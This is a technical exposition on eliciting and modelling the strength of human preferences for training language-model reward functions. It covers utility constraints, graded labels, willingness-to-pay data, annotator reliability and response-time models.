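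The compatible utilities are the functions that pass all these tests. Under Suppes and Winet's axioms, only one remains once the scale is normalised. In general there are many, and each new answer either removes some or changes nothing. If one policy is better than another under all of them, no further consistent answer can reverse that ranking.

### One judgement about a middle option

Suppose an annotator prefers a working answer, $a$, to a vague answer, $b$, and prefers $b$ to no answer, $c$. One policy always gives $b$, and another gives $a$ half the time and $c$ the other half. If we set the utilities $u(a)=1$ and $u(c)=0$, the first policy's average utility is $u(b)$ and the second's is 1/2.

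Her ordering can't settle which policy is better, because $u(b)$ could be anything between 0 and 1. At 0.9 the vague policy wins easily and at 0.1 it loses easily. Now she adds that getting from $b$ to $a$ is a bigger step than getting from $c$ to $b$. In numbers,

$$1-u(b)\;\ge\;u(b)-0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(b)\le \tfrac12 .$$

The gamble is now at least as good under every compatible utility, and strictly better if she meant "strictly bigger". The developer still knows $u(b)$ only roughly, since it could be 0.02 or 0.48, but she doesn't need more precision for this decision.

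If the second policy produced the working answer only 20% of the time, the same judgement would not settle the choice. The annotator can't add anything by ranking more differences either. Three options give only two separate steps, which she has already compared, and the step from $c$ to $a$ is obviously larger than either. So even with a complete ranking of differences, $u(b)$ could lie anywhere in half of the scale, because three options are too few to supply midpoints.

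### Checking every compatible utility

With more options, nobody wants to do this by hand. Let $u_i$ be the unknown utility of option $i$, and let $\pi_i$ and $\rho_i$ be the probabilities that two policies give it. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, look for the compatible utility that is worst for the policy $\pi$:

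$$\min_{u}\; \sum_i (\pi_i-\rho_i)\,u_i$$

subject to

$$u_{\text{best}}=1,\qquad u_{\text{worst}}=0,\qquad 0\le u_i\le 1,$$

$$u_i-u_j\ge\delta \quad\text{for each strict preference,}$$

$$(u_i-u_j)-(u_k-u_l)\ge\delta \quad\text{for each strictly larger improvement,}$$

and an equation for each tie. If the minimum is zero or more, $\pi$ is at least as good as $\rho$ under every compatible utility. This is a linear programme, since every unknown appears only multiplied by a fixed number, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

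For the working and vague answers, the programme minimises $\tfrac12-u(b)$. With the judgement about steps, $u(b)$ is at most $(1-\delta)/2$, so the minimum is $\delta/2$ and the gamble is better. Without that judgement, $u(b)$ can be as high as $1-\delta$, so the minimum is $\delta-\tfrac12$, which is negative for any threshold $\delta$ below a half.

The method also works when the probabilities are uncertain, provided that linear bounds describe the uncertainty. One then solves a separate programme for each corner of the set of possible probabilities. Jansen and colleagues give an example in their 2018 report with four outcomes, which one might label excellent, good, poor and terrible. One action leads to either the terrible or the excellent outcome, and the other to either the good or the poor one:

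| | State 1 (probability at most 50%) | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Terrible | Excellent |
| Second action | Good | Poor |

The person says only that going from poor to excellent is a bigger improvement than going from terrible to good. The first action gives an excellent outcome instead of a poor one in state 2, but a terrible outcome instead of a good one in state 1. Since state 2 is at least as likely as state 1, the first action is better under every utility function compatible with what the person said. A cautious rule that compares only the ranking of the worst outcomes would choose the second action, because poor is better than terrible.

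### Adding improvements across prompts

The two relations suit prompts well because $R_2$ can compare improvements on different prompts even if $R_1$ doesn't compare responses across them. One such comparison would let each developer in the proof of Whitfill and Slocum's theorem identify the model she prefers, if the two prompts are equally common and the models differ only in which prompt gets its better response.

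The three-prompt example, which compares one medical correction with two small improvements in spelling and style, is harder to settle. An annotator may judge the medical correction larger than either small improvement, but that doesn't determine whether it outweighs the two combined. The correction outweighs them if the gains are 100 against 0.2 and 0.2, as before, but does not if they are 3 against 2 and 2.

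There is a simple rule for when the ranking is enough. Assume equally common prompts with two responses each, and number them from the largest improvement, $g_1$, to the smallest, $g_n$. Let $d_k$ be how much more often the first model gives the better response on prompt $k$, with a negative value if it does so less often. Write $D_k=d_1+\dots+d_k$ for the running total. The difference in total reward is

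$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k\,g_k \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} D_k\,(g_k-g_{k+1}),\qquad g_{n+1}=0.$$

Every bracket on the right is zero or positive. If the running total never falls below zero, the first model is at least as good whatever the sizes of the improvements. If it ever does, the second model is better for some sizes with the same ranking. In the three-prompt case the running totals are 1, 0 and −1, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which model is better.

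More options can help, as they did for Suppes and Winet. Suppose the annotator also sees a medical answer that is harmless but incomplete. She judges that the step from dangerous to harmless is larger than one of the small improvements, and that the step from harmless to accurate is larger than the other. Because the first step ends where the second begins, they add up to the whole medical correction, which must therefore be larger than the two small improvements combined. If a dataset has only one pair of responses per prompt, its improvements can't be joined in this way, and even a perfect ranking of them would not show how many small ones add up to more than a large one.

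### When neither policy wins under every utility

Go back to the policy that gives a working answer 20% of the time and otherwise none. It averages 0.2, while the vague policy gets something between 0 and 0.5. The cleanest remedy is another question, for example whether the annotator would accept that 20% gamble in place of the vague answer. If she isn't available, the developer needs a rule for choosing despite her ignorance, and common rules disagree about this case:

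| Rule | What it compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best guaranteed average | 0.2 for the gamble; close to 0 for the vague answer | Gamble |
| Best possible average | 0.2 for the gamble; close to 0.5 for the vague answer | Vague answer |
| Smallest possible regret | Up to 0.3 lost by choosing the gamble; up to 0.2 by choosing the vague answer | Vague answer |

The regret rule picks the option that minimises the most one could lose by not choosing the other. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes it as a popular choice when only bounds on a person's utility are known. Jansen and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a more modest approach, which discards only the policies that some other policy beats and reports the rest as undecided. In this example, that approach would keep both policies.

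Raising the threshold can also decide between the options. At $\delta=0.2$, $u(b)$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so the vague answer is at least as good as the gamble. Jansen and colleagues suggest increasing $\delta$ until a decision rule separates the options, then asking the person whether she is happy to ignore utility differences smaller than $\delta$. They are right to ask, because the threshold adds the assumption that everything she called better is better by at least a fixed share of the whole range, which is itself a claim about preference strength. The largest possible threshold also shrinks as the list grows. With ten options in strict order, $\delta$ can't exceed 1/9, and if the person strictly ranks all 45 differences between them, it can't exceed 1/45.

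### Contradictory answers

Before comparing policies, the developer should check that at least one utility satisfies all the answers. If none does, the constraints are infeasible. Jansen and colleagues test for this with another linear programme, in which they replace $\delta$ in the constraints with an unknown $\varepsilon$ and maximise $\varepsilon$. The answers are consistent if the maximum is above zero. The maximum is also the largest value of $\delta$ for which the constraints can be satisfied. In the example with working, vague and missing answers, the maximum is 1/3, at $u(b)=1/3$.

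Suppose the same annotator says a week later that the step from $c$ to $b$ is the bigger one. Her two answers require both $1-2u(b)\ge\varepsilon$ and $2u(b)-1\ge\varepsilon$. Adding these inequalities gives $0\ge 2\varepsilon$, so the test fails.

A developer can absorb such conflicts with slack variables. She gives each answer $m$ its own non-negative allowance $s_m$, lets the answer fall short by that amount, and minimises the total:

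$$\min_{u,\,s}\;\sum_m s_m \quad\text{subject to}\quad (u_i-u_j)-(u_k-u_l)\ge\delta-s_m,\quad s_m\ge 0,$$

with the same allowance in the constraints for simple preferences. If two annotators say that the step from $b$ to $a$ is bigger and one says that it is smaller, the minimum total is $2\delta$. It occurs at $u(b)=(1-\delta)/2$, which satisfies the majority and charges the whole shortfall to the dissenter. With one answer on each side the total is also $2\delta$, but a range of values around 1/2 achieves it, so the programme leaves the dispute unresolved. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) likewise extends its optimisation to allow for erroneous answers, and traces contradictions both to contaminated data and to people who don't follow expected utility theory.

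Some contradictions in people's preferences are systematic. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews experiments by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which people compared options on two criteria, either by choosing between them or by adjusting one until the two were equally good. The more prominent criterion counted for more when people chose than when they adjusted. Fitting a single utility with slack variables would treat these stable differences as errors and produce a compromise that matches neither method. It may be more accurate to leave such pairs unranked, which a preference system permits.

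### Two ways to ask fewer questions

Asking about every pair of improvements quickly becomes impractical. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, count up to 45 questions to order ten options and up to 4,950 to order the differences between them. The second figure is a loose upper bound because it counts each difference in both directions. Once the person has ordered the options, there are 45 improvements and 990 pairs of them. A standard sorting method would need at most 207 questions to rank the improvements if the person's answers were complete and transitive, which is still more than four times the 45 questions for ordering the options.

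Jansen and colleagues propose two procedures that ask only the 45 original questions and collect something extra with each answer.

**Consideration times.** A computer measures how long the person takes over each choice, and the analyst treats a faster choice as a stronger preference. If speed and strength always correspond exactly, and indifference always takes longest, the analyst can recover the person's whole preference system from the 45 answers. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a jewellery trader, who can rank two very different gems at a glance but needs instruments to rank two similar ones. However, a reader also spots an obvious spelling mistake at a glance, so the procedure would record a strong preference for correcting it even if the reader cares little about it.

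A further assumption reduces the questions again. Suppose the reciprocals of the times add up in the way that utility differences do. If choosing $a$ over $b$ takes 2 seconds and choosing $b$ over $c$ takes 3, then choosing $a$ over $c$ should take

$$t_{ac}=\frac{t_{ab}\,t_{bc}}{t_{ab}+t_{bc}}=\frac{2\times 3}{2+3}=1.2\text{ seconds},$$

and nobody needs to ask. In the luckiest sequence, nine questions then cover ten options. Jansen and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, because it treats seconds as a cardinal measure of preference.

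**Strength labels.** The person labels each preference with a strength from 1 to $r$ and labels indifference 0. She can also use two special labels, "can't compare" and "better, but I can't say by how much". The analyst assumes that a higher strength label means a larger improvement, and concludes nothing from two equal labels above 0. If she uses the labels correctly, everything the analyst records is true, but some comparisons will be missing, and how many depends on how she spreads her labels. For example, if she uses five strength labels equally often on 45 improvements, the analyst learns which improvement is larger in 810 of the 990 pairs. With three labels used equally often, the number is 675.

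When several improvements get the same label, the person can label them again, comparing them only with each other, and repeat this for any ties that remain. Jansen and colleagues prove that this recovers the full ranking with as few as two labels, but the guarantee is weak because it allows up to 25 rounds for ten options and five labels.

Labelling saves more questions as the dataset grows. Ranking the improvements on HelpSteer2's 6,765 training prompts by direct comparison could take about 80,000 questions, even with an efficient sorting method, whereas labelling them takes one label per pair.

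Jansen and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, questioning can stop before the preference system is complete because the answers already determine the best decision. If earlier respondents had similar preferences, their answers can guide which pair to ask about next. All the guarantees apply to an ideal respondent who follows the assumptions exactly. How closely real people follow them is an empirical question.

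### Ratios, bounds and intervals

Ranked differences are only one kind of partial information. Wang (2024), in *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information*, also uses statements about ratios, absolute differences and lower bounds. Each kind narrows the utility of the vague answer by a different amount:

| Kind of judgement | Example | Possible values of $u(b)$ |
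|---|---|---|
| Order | $a$ is better than $b$, and $b$ is better than $c$ | 0 to 1 |
| Ranked differences | The step from $b$ to $a$ is bigger than the step from $c$ to $b$ | 0 to 0.5 |
| Lower bound | The step from $b$ to $a$ is at least 60% of the whole range | 0 to 0.4 |
| Ratio | The step from $b$ to $a$ is at least three times the step from $c$ to $b$ | 0 to 0.25 |
| Interval | $b$ is between 20% and 30% of the way from $c$ to $a$ | 0.2 to 0.3 |

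Bounds, intervals and ratios are all linear constraints, so they fit into the same programme. Bounds and intervals refer to the whole range, so the annotator needs a best and a worst option in mind, which is awkward if the responses answer thousands of unrelated prompts. For a ratio, she only has to compare the two improvements in question.

Ratios can also compare one large improvement with the sum of smaller ones, which ranked differences couldn't do in the three-prompt example. If the medical correction is at least twice as large as each of the two small improvements, it is at least as large as both together. To show the same for a thousand small improvements, the annotator would have to judge that the correction is at least a thousand times as large as each. More precise statements are also riskier. If she says "three times" when the truth is "twice", the compatible set excludes the true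 utility, and the programme detects the error only if another answer conflicts with it.

Wang picks the utility that minimises a measure called cross-entropy, subject to the constraints, and uses it to calculate the decision weights. This always gives an answer, but when more than one utility fits the person's judgements, the choice between them depends on the selection rule.

### Why the method doesn't scale to language models

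A linear programme needs a constraint only for each answer that somebody gave, so a large number of possible comparisons isn't a problem in itself. Responses that nobody has judged are a harder problem. A language model can write far more responses than anyone could list, and nearly everything it writes after training will be new. Each new response would add an unknown utility that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If most of the probability under both policies falls on such responses, there will almost always be one compatible utility function that favours the first policy and another that favours the second, so the programme can't determine which policy is better.

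The developer therefore has to assume that similar responses have similar rewards. One way is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, as Chidambaram and colleagues do:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,f_k(x,y).$$

The unknowns are now the weights, so an answer about one pair of responses constrains the reward of every other response. The constraints remain linear, so the developer can still check whether one policy wins under every compatible set of weights. But someone has to choose the features, and if they leave out something people care about, a policy can pass this check and still be the wrong choice.

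Reward models avoid that choice by learning their own features, but this makes the reward nonlinear in the model's weights. One could freeze every layer except the last, which is linear, and run the linear programme on that layer's weights. But the last layer often has thousands of weights, so a modest set of answers would probably be compatible with some weights that favour one policy and others that favour the alternative. Developers instead fit one reward function by minimising a loss that adds a penalty when the rewards contradict an answer, much as slack does in a linear programme. *ResponseRank*, which learns from ranked differences, works in this way. This gives a single estimate, and other rewards compatible with the answers may favour a different policy. Linear programmes over rewards remain practical for sequential tasks with few enough situations to list.

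## Asking people how strong a preference is

The strength labels in the last section work perfectly if the annotator gives a higher label whenever her preference is stronger. But a developer may hire thousands of annotators, each with her own idea of what "much better" means.

Developers mostly ask about strength in one of three ways. They offer graded categories, they collect a rating for each response and subtract, or they ask what the better response would be worth in money. (Robotics researchers have also used sliders.)

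### Graded categories

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed annotators a prompt and two responses and asked whether one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. A seventh option covered pairs in which both responses were too poor to rank. They left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. They coded the grades as 1, 2 and 3, made negative if the first response was better.

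To use these grades, an annotator needs two cutoffs, $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the strength of her preference is $s$, her label is

$$k=\begin{cases}1 & 0<s\le c_1\\ 2 & c_1<s\le c_2\\ 3 & s>c_2.\end{cases}$$

The question doesn't define the cutoffs between grades. Suppose one person's cutoffs are $1 and $5. She grades an improvement worth 50 cents as 1, one worth $3 as 2, and one worth $50 as 3, so the third improvement is worth a hundred times as much as the first. The codes 1, 2 and 10 would represent her answers just as well as 1, 2 and 3. The top grade also has no upper limit, so an improvement worth $6 gets the same label as one worth $600.

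The spacing between the codes matters when researchers do arithmetic with them. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. If three annotators answer 1, 1 and 3, the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2. But if the preferences behind those labels were worth 50 cents, 50 cents and $50, their average would be $17, which belongs in the top grade.

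Grading the strength of a preference adds little work for an annotator who has already compared two responses, but collecting enough labels to trust the grades takes more. Wang and colleagues sent each pair to three to five people, who each also wrote a justification. They dropped 10% of the pairs because the labels differed too much, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. The average rounds to zero when, for example, two people slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, which is likely when annotators have to choose between equally good responses.

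### Subtracting separate ratings

The same annotators had also rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4 for the dataset described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Subtracting one response's rating from another's gives a gap between −4 and 4. This cancels the effect of a harsh annotator who gives every response one point less than her colleagues do. It doesn't cancel a tendency to spread ratings more widely, and it treats an improvement from 0 to 1 as equal to one from 3 to 4.

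Ratings are also coarse. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better, and two excellent responses both get a 4. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

Subtracting one rating from another combines their errors. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the gap has twice the variance of the error in a single rating. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses one after the other, which should help because any error common to both ratings cancels. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ratings with direct comparisons for judgements of how attractive images are. Five annotators agreed with each other more when they compared images directly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.373, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than when the comparisons were derived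 from their ratings (0.306). The difference is modest and may not carry over to text.

Ratings are the most laborious format. HelpSteer2 had an average of 3.41 annotators score each response on five qualities, and discarded about half of all annotations. But ratings let a developer distinguish a pair of good responses from a pair of poor ones.

Comparing grades with rating gaps does not settle whether grades are evenly spaced. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, slight preferences most often went with a gap of one point (58% of the time), and 93.4% of the strongest preferences went with a gap of three or four. This pattern is consistent with grade 3 being about three times as strong as grade 1, but the annotators had rated both responses just before they chose a grade, so they had a reason to make the two answers match. Rating points may also be unequal in size, in which case the match only shows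 that the two scales are uneven in similar ways.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to express preference strength in money instead. Labellers ranked the better response first and entered the most they would pay to get it rather than the worse one.

Unlike grades, dollar amounts are evenly spaced measures of preference if each extra dollar matters equally to the labeller however much she has already spent. This is a reasonable assumption for small sums. A dollar can still reflect different strengths of preference in different people, since a student and a surgeon may care equally about an improvement but name very different prices.

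The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, a mixture of undergraduates and freelancers. The conversations come from Anthropic's preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare unnamed models. The labellers said that adding a price made each item take roughly 6–10% longer. If this anecdotal figure is right, adding prices to a 1,000-hour project would cost only another $900 to $1,500 at the $15 an hour that Whitfill and Slocum paid.

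The prices are harder to interpret. A labeller who reads an answer to a stranger's medical question has no use for it herself, and she could reasonably give the price she would pay, the price she guesses the stranger would pay, or the price she thinks the answer ought to have. Whitfill and Slocum also paid bonuses for agreement between labellers, which rewarded them for guessing what a colleague would enter.

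Nobody paid anything, either, and people often name higher prices when the money is imaginary, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum accept this risk because experiments have often found little difference between real and imaginary payments, and they cite a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues. It found that the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, though some ratios were far higher. Exaggeration is harmful when it is uneven, since overstating every price by 35% would only rescale all the rewards together. A labeller who triples her price for anything related to safety, because it feels wrong to be stingy about it, changes which improvements look most valuable. We can't infer from studies of consumer goods how much this happens with chatbot answers.

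### Differences in how people use a scale

Two annotators with identical preferences can give different labels because their cutoffs differ. Labels can also differ because one annotator cares more or happened to see pairs with larger differences. It is hard to tell from the labels alone which explanation applies.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which used over 6,400 annotators. The overall labels for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster around one response being "better" than the other, while those for multilingual prompts cluster near zero. One company supplied the annotators for the first three groups and another supplied the multilingual annotators, so they suspect that the first company trained people to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, in which case the responses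 really were closer in quality.

The usual remedy is to standardise each annotator's strengths by dividing them by their standard deviation, so that everybody's labels have the same spread. Subtracting the annotator's average as well would move the zero point, which means "no difference", and could turn a slight preference into its opposite. Standardising assumes that all annotators would have the same spread if they used the scale in the same way. If one annotator values improvements to medical answers at $10 and $30, and another values improvements to trivia answers at $1 and $3, standardising makes the trivia improvements count as much as the medical ones.

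Whitfill and Slocum standardise in this way, citing their theorem on rescaling rewards, which requires the same constant for every prompt. Only one labeller judged each item in their training data, so dividing by a different number for each labeller can multiply different prompts by different constants. This corrects the data if the labellers differed only in how they used money, but distorts it if some labellers saw more important items than others. CardinalPrefs also mixes two units, because some judgements are in dollars and others are multiples of a reference improvement whose value was set at 1.

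A more cautious remedy is to compare strengths only within an annotator, so that the developer never compares one person's 3 with another person's 1. This assumes only that each annotator's cutoffs stay the same over time and across topics, but it rules out most comparisons. With five annotators who each label 5,000 pairs, about 20% of all possible comparisons between labels remain. HelpSteer3 has about 19 labels per annotator if three are kept for each pair, which leaves less than 0.02%. *ResponseRank* groups labels by annotator, and its experiments have to sample the data so that each annotator contributes enough of them.

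A third possibility is to have all labellers judge some of the same pairs. If one labeller's prices for fifty shared pairs are consistently twice as high as another's, the developer can halve that labeller's prices. This assumes that the labellers care equally about those fifty pairs on average, which is still an assumption about people's values, but at least the comparison uses the same pairs.

### Do the CardinalPrefs checks hold up?

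Whitfill and Slocum give two statistical arguments that the payments contain information that the Bradley–Terry model misses. Neither works as well as they suggest.

They first look at how the payments are distributed. After standardising, the payments have a higher peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the logistic function in that model describes the noise in choices about one pair, and doesn't restrict how preference strengths vary between pairs. If every pair in a dataset had a reward difference of exactly 1, the distribution of strengths would be a single spike, and people could still pick the better response 73% of the time, as the model predicts. Testing the model requires repeated choices about the same pairs. For example, if people choose $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry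 predicts that they choose $a$ over $c$ 88% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue from prediction errors. They trained one model on the payments and another with ordinary DPO on the order alone, then measured how far each model's implicit reward differences were from the payments on held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments. They reason that if the payments had added only noise, the two errors would have been similar.

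Squared error depends on units, but DPO is trained without information about the units. Suppose two payments are 1 and 3 and a model predicts 3 and 9. The ratio is right, but the mean squared error is 20. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments for training so that their standard deviation matched that of Bradley–Terry models, which removes the most basic mismatch. However, they don't report rescaling DPO's predictions before comparing errors, and the size of those predictions depends on how long training runs.

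The model trained on payments would probably beat the DPO model even if the payments held no information about preference strength. If the amounts were shuffled among the pairs while the winners stayed the same, a model trained on them would still learn roughly how large a payment usually is, and DPO would not. Both models also put the two responses in the right order only about 51% of the time on held-out data, and a model that can barely tell which response wins can reduce its squared error just by predicting small differences. Predicting zero for every pair would give a squared error 55.92% lower than predictions unrelated to the payments whose variance was 1.27 times the mean squared payment.

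It would be fairer to multiply each model's predictions by a single number, fitted on separate data, before measuring the error, and to include a model trained on shuffled payments. In Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with choices between whole models, using the payments raised the share of correct choices from 83% to 90%, which is better evidence that the payments are informative.

Agreement between the labellers is a more direct test, but there is little data on it. Whitfill and Slocum found a "congruence" of about 67% on a small separate set, but they did not define the measure.

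### How reliable are the labels?

Most published figures use quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{average squared difference between two annotators' labels}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}.$$

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Differences between labels are squared, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts 36 times as much as one between 2 and 3.

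Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to individual annotations in HelpSteer2, including those that the public version left out. They also studied MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs in which four annotators each marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or declared a tie. Their figures are much lower than those for the filtered datasets:

| Labels | Little or no filtering | After filtering |
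|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness of one response | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, rating gaps | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2, graded preferences | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3, graded preferences | – | 0.890 |
| MultiPref, graded preferences | 0.268 | – |

The filters for graded preferences keep the three labels closest to each other and discard the pair if even those are more than two points apart. That guarantees higher agreement, so the right-hand column describes the data a developer trains on and says little about how well people agree. (Part of the rise for helpfulness ratings came from clearer guidelines and from removing unreliable annotators.)

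Even a high kappa may not show agreement about strength. Suppose annotators always agreed on the winner but chose a strength of 1, 2 or 3 at random. If labels were scored from −3 to 3 and each response won equally often, the average squared difference between two annotators' labels would be 1.33, compared with 9.33 by chance. Kappa would then be 0.86, which is close to the published figures. To find out whether strength labels are reliable, developers should measure agreement on strength only among pairs where annotators chose the same winner.

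Strong labels also sometimes conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs, annotators judged opposite responses to be significantly better. The figure was 15% in HelpSteer2, where they counted a rating gap of at least two points as significant. They traced most disagreements to vague prompts or to matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be. Averaging such labels gives a weak preference that may not match any annotator's view.

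The filter also undermines the HelpSteer3 audit by Khorasani and colleagues, in which the missing annotator always agreed with the others when their grades were higher. Suppose two annotators prefer the second response and the third prefers the first. The third label is −1 or lower, and the filter allows a spread of at most two points, so neither of the other labels can be above 1. The filter keeps an opposing label only if both other annotators said "slightly better", which guarantees the 100% agreement at higher grades. The audit can't show that stronger grades predict agreement unless somebody repeats it on unfiltered labels.

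Asking the same person twice avoids the problem of differing tastes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people rejudge a total of 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". Stronger preferences were more consistent in this sample, as one would hope, but the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. The test also counts people as consistent if they preferred the same response but moved from "much better" to "slightly better".

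*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistently people repeat their ratings, though they rated how similar two responses were, not which was better. When the order of the responses was reversed, annotators gave exactly the same overall rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. People can evidently use a short scale consistently for some judgements, but a larger test is needed to find out whether they can do so for preference strength.

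### A procedure for collecting strength labels

1. **Run a pilot.** Have every annotator label the same 50 to 100 pairs, chosen to run from trivial differences to serious ones. Discuss the disagreements and write examples of each grade into the instructions. If a large share of labels falls in the top grade, add a higher one.
2. **Offer "no difference".** Keep it separate from "I can't judge this" and "both are unusable". About 26% of MultiPref's annotations are ties, according to *ResponseRank*, and a forced choice would have turned these into arbitrary preferences. If annotators overuse the option, ask them for a short reason.
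3. **Plant shared and identical items.** Include some of the pilot pairs in everyone's later work, so that differences in scale use can be measured on the same material. Add a few pairs in which the two responses are identical, where the only sensible answer is "no difference".
4. **Repeat some items.** Show them again several days later with the responses swapped, which also reveals any habit of favouring one position. Record separately whether the winner and the strength stayed the same. With 100 independent repeats and 75% consistency, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so splitting the results by grade takes several hundred.
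5. **Check triples for contradictions.** Take three responses to one prompt and ask about all three pairs. An annotator who prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$ has contradicted herself. Compare the result with chance: *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calculates that random answers are consistent 13 times in 27 when ties are allowed. Without ties it is 6 times in 8, so the check is much less revealing. Some apparent contradictions are innocent, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.
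6. **Check strengths on the same triples.** If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, the grade for $a$ over $c$ should be at least as high as the other two. Payments should add up, so $2 and $3 for the two steps should give about $5 for the whole. If they consistently fall short, the numbers don't have the fixed spacing that was the reason for asking about money.
7. **Keep the raw labels.** Store each one with the annotator's identity and the order in which the responses appeared. Report agreement before and after filtering, and separately for the winner and the strength.

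## Reading strength from response times and annotator agreement

How quickly an annotator chooses and whether other annotators agree with her give some clues about the strength of her preference, even if nobody asks her about it. A website can time her clicks without extra effort from her, whereas giving grades or prices takes effort. When Jansen and colleagues used consideration times, they assumed an ideal respondent who always answers faster when her preference is stronger. Real response times vary a lot by chance, so a developer needs a model of how long decisions take.

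### The drift-diffusion model

The model that psychologists most often use for choices between two options is the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until she has enough to decide. Let $d$ be how much more she values the first option than the second. After time $t$, her evidence is

$$E(t) = d\,t + B(t),$$

where $B(t)$ is Brownian motion, a random noise with mean zero and variance $t$. She picks the first option if the evidence reaches a boundary $a$ before it reaches $-a$, and otherwise picks the second. The larger the difference in value, the faster and more consistent her choices are. The boundary represents caution, so raising it makes her slower but more consistent.

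The probability $p$ that she picks the first option follows from the fact that $e^{-2dE(t)}$ has an average of 1 at every moment. The evidence ends at $a$ with probability $p$ and at $-a$ otherwise, so

$$p\,e^{-2ad} + (1-p)\,e^{2ad} = 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of $2ad$. Now let $T$ be the decision time, and let $C$ be 1 if she picks the first option and $-1$ if she picks the second. Her evidence at the moment of decision is $aC$. Its average must equal $d$ times the average decision time, because the noise averages out to zero. So $a\,\mathbb{E}[C] = d\,\mathbb{E}[T]$, or

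$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{d}{a}.$$

Mean choice divided by mean decision time is therefore proportional to the difference in utility. With a boundary of 1, the model gives these values:

| Utility difference | Picks the better option | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
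| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |

Raising the difference from 2 to 3 barely changes the choices but cuts the mean decision time by almost a third. If a person made each choice 100 times, she would pick the worse option about twice when the difference is 2 and probably never when it is 3. Those counts are hard to tell apart, but her mean times would typically differ by about four standard errors. A single decision time is much less informative, since the standard deviation is 0.32 when the difference is 2.

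### What a response time measures

With only binary choices, a developer can't tell a small reward gap with little noise from a large gap with a lot of noise, but response times could solve this problem. Multiplying the noise $B(t)$ by any constant changes the choice probabilities, but the noise still averages zero, so the ratio remains $d/a$.

This only works if the boundary is the same for every prompt. An annotator who doubles her boundary for medical questions, because mistakes there are serious, will appear to care half as much about those questions. The speed at which evidence builds up must also reflect how much she values the improvement, not how easy it is to see. Otherwise correcting an obvious misspelling will look more important than it is, as it did with consideration times.

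Part of any response time is spent reading, which psychologists include in "non-decision time" and subtract. Failing to subtract it compresses the differences. If reading adds 1 to both mean times in the last two rows of the table, the ratios become 0.65 and 0.75 instead of 2 and 3. Researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but for text it may depend on the passage.

### Learning from repeated questions

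Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a learning method on this ratio in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. Their algorithm chooses which pairs to ask a person about in order to find her favourite option within a limited total time. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features. For each pair, it divides her mean choice by her mean decision time, then fits the weights to these ratios by linear regression. This gives the weights divided by $a$, which is enough to rank the options.

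Response times help most when preferences are strong. With choices alone, the information from a pair is proportional to the variance of the choice, which for a boundary of 1 is 0.07 at a difference of 2 and 0.01 at a difference of 3. With response times, the corresponding quantity is the mean decision time, which is 0.48 and 0.33 at the same differences. This comparison overstates the gain, because the theorem assigns every pair the smallest mean time in the dataset. The theorem also doesn't establish any gain for weak preferences, where response times added little in simulations but did no harm.

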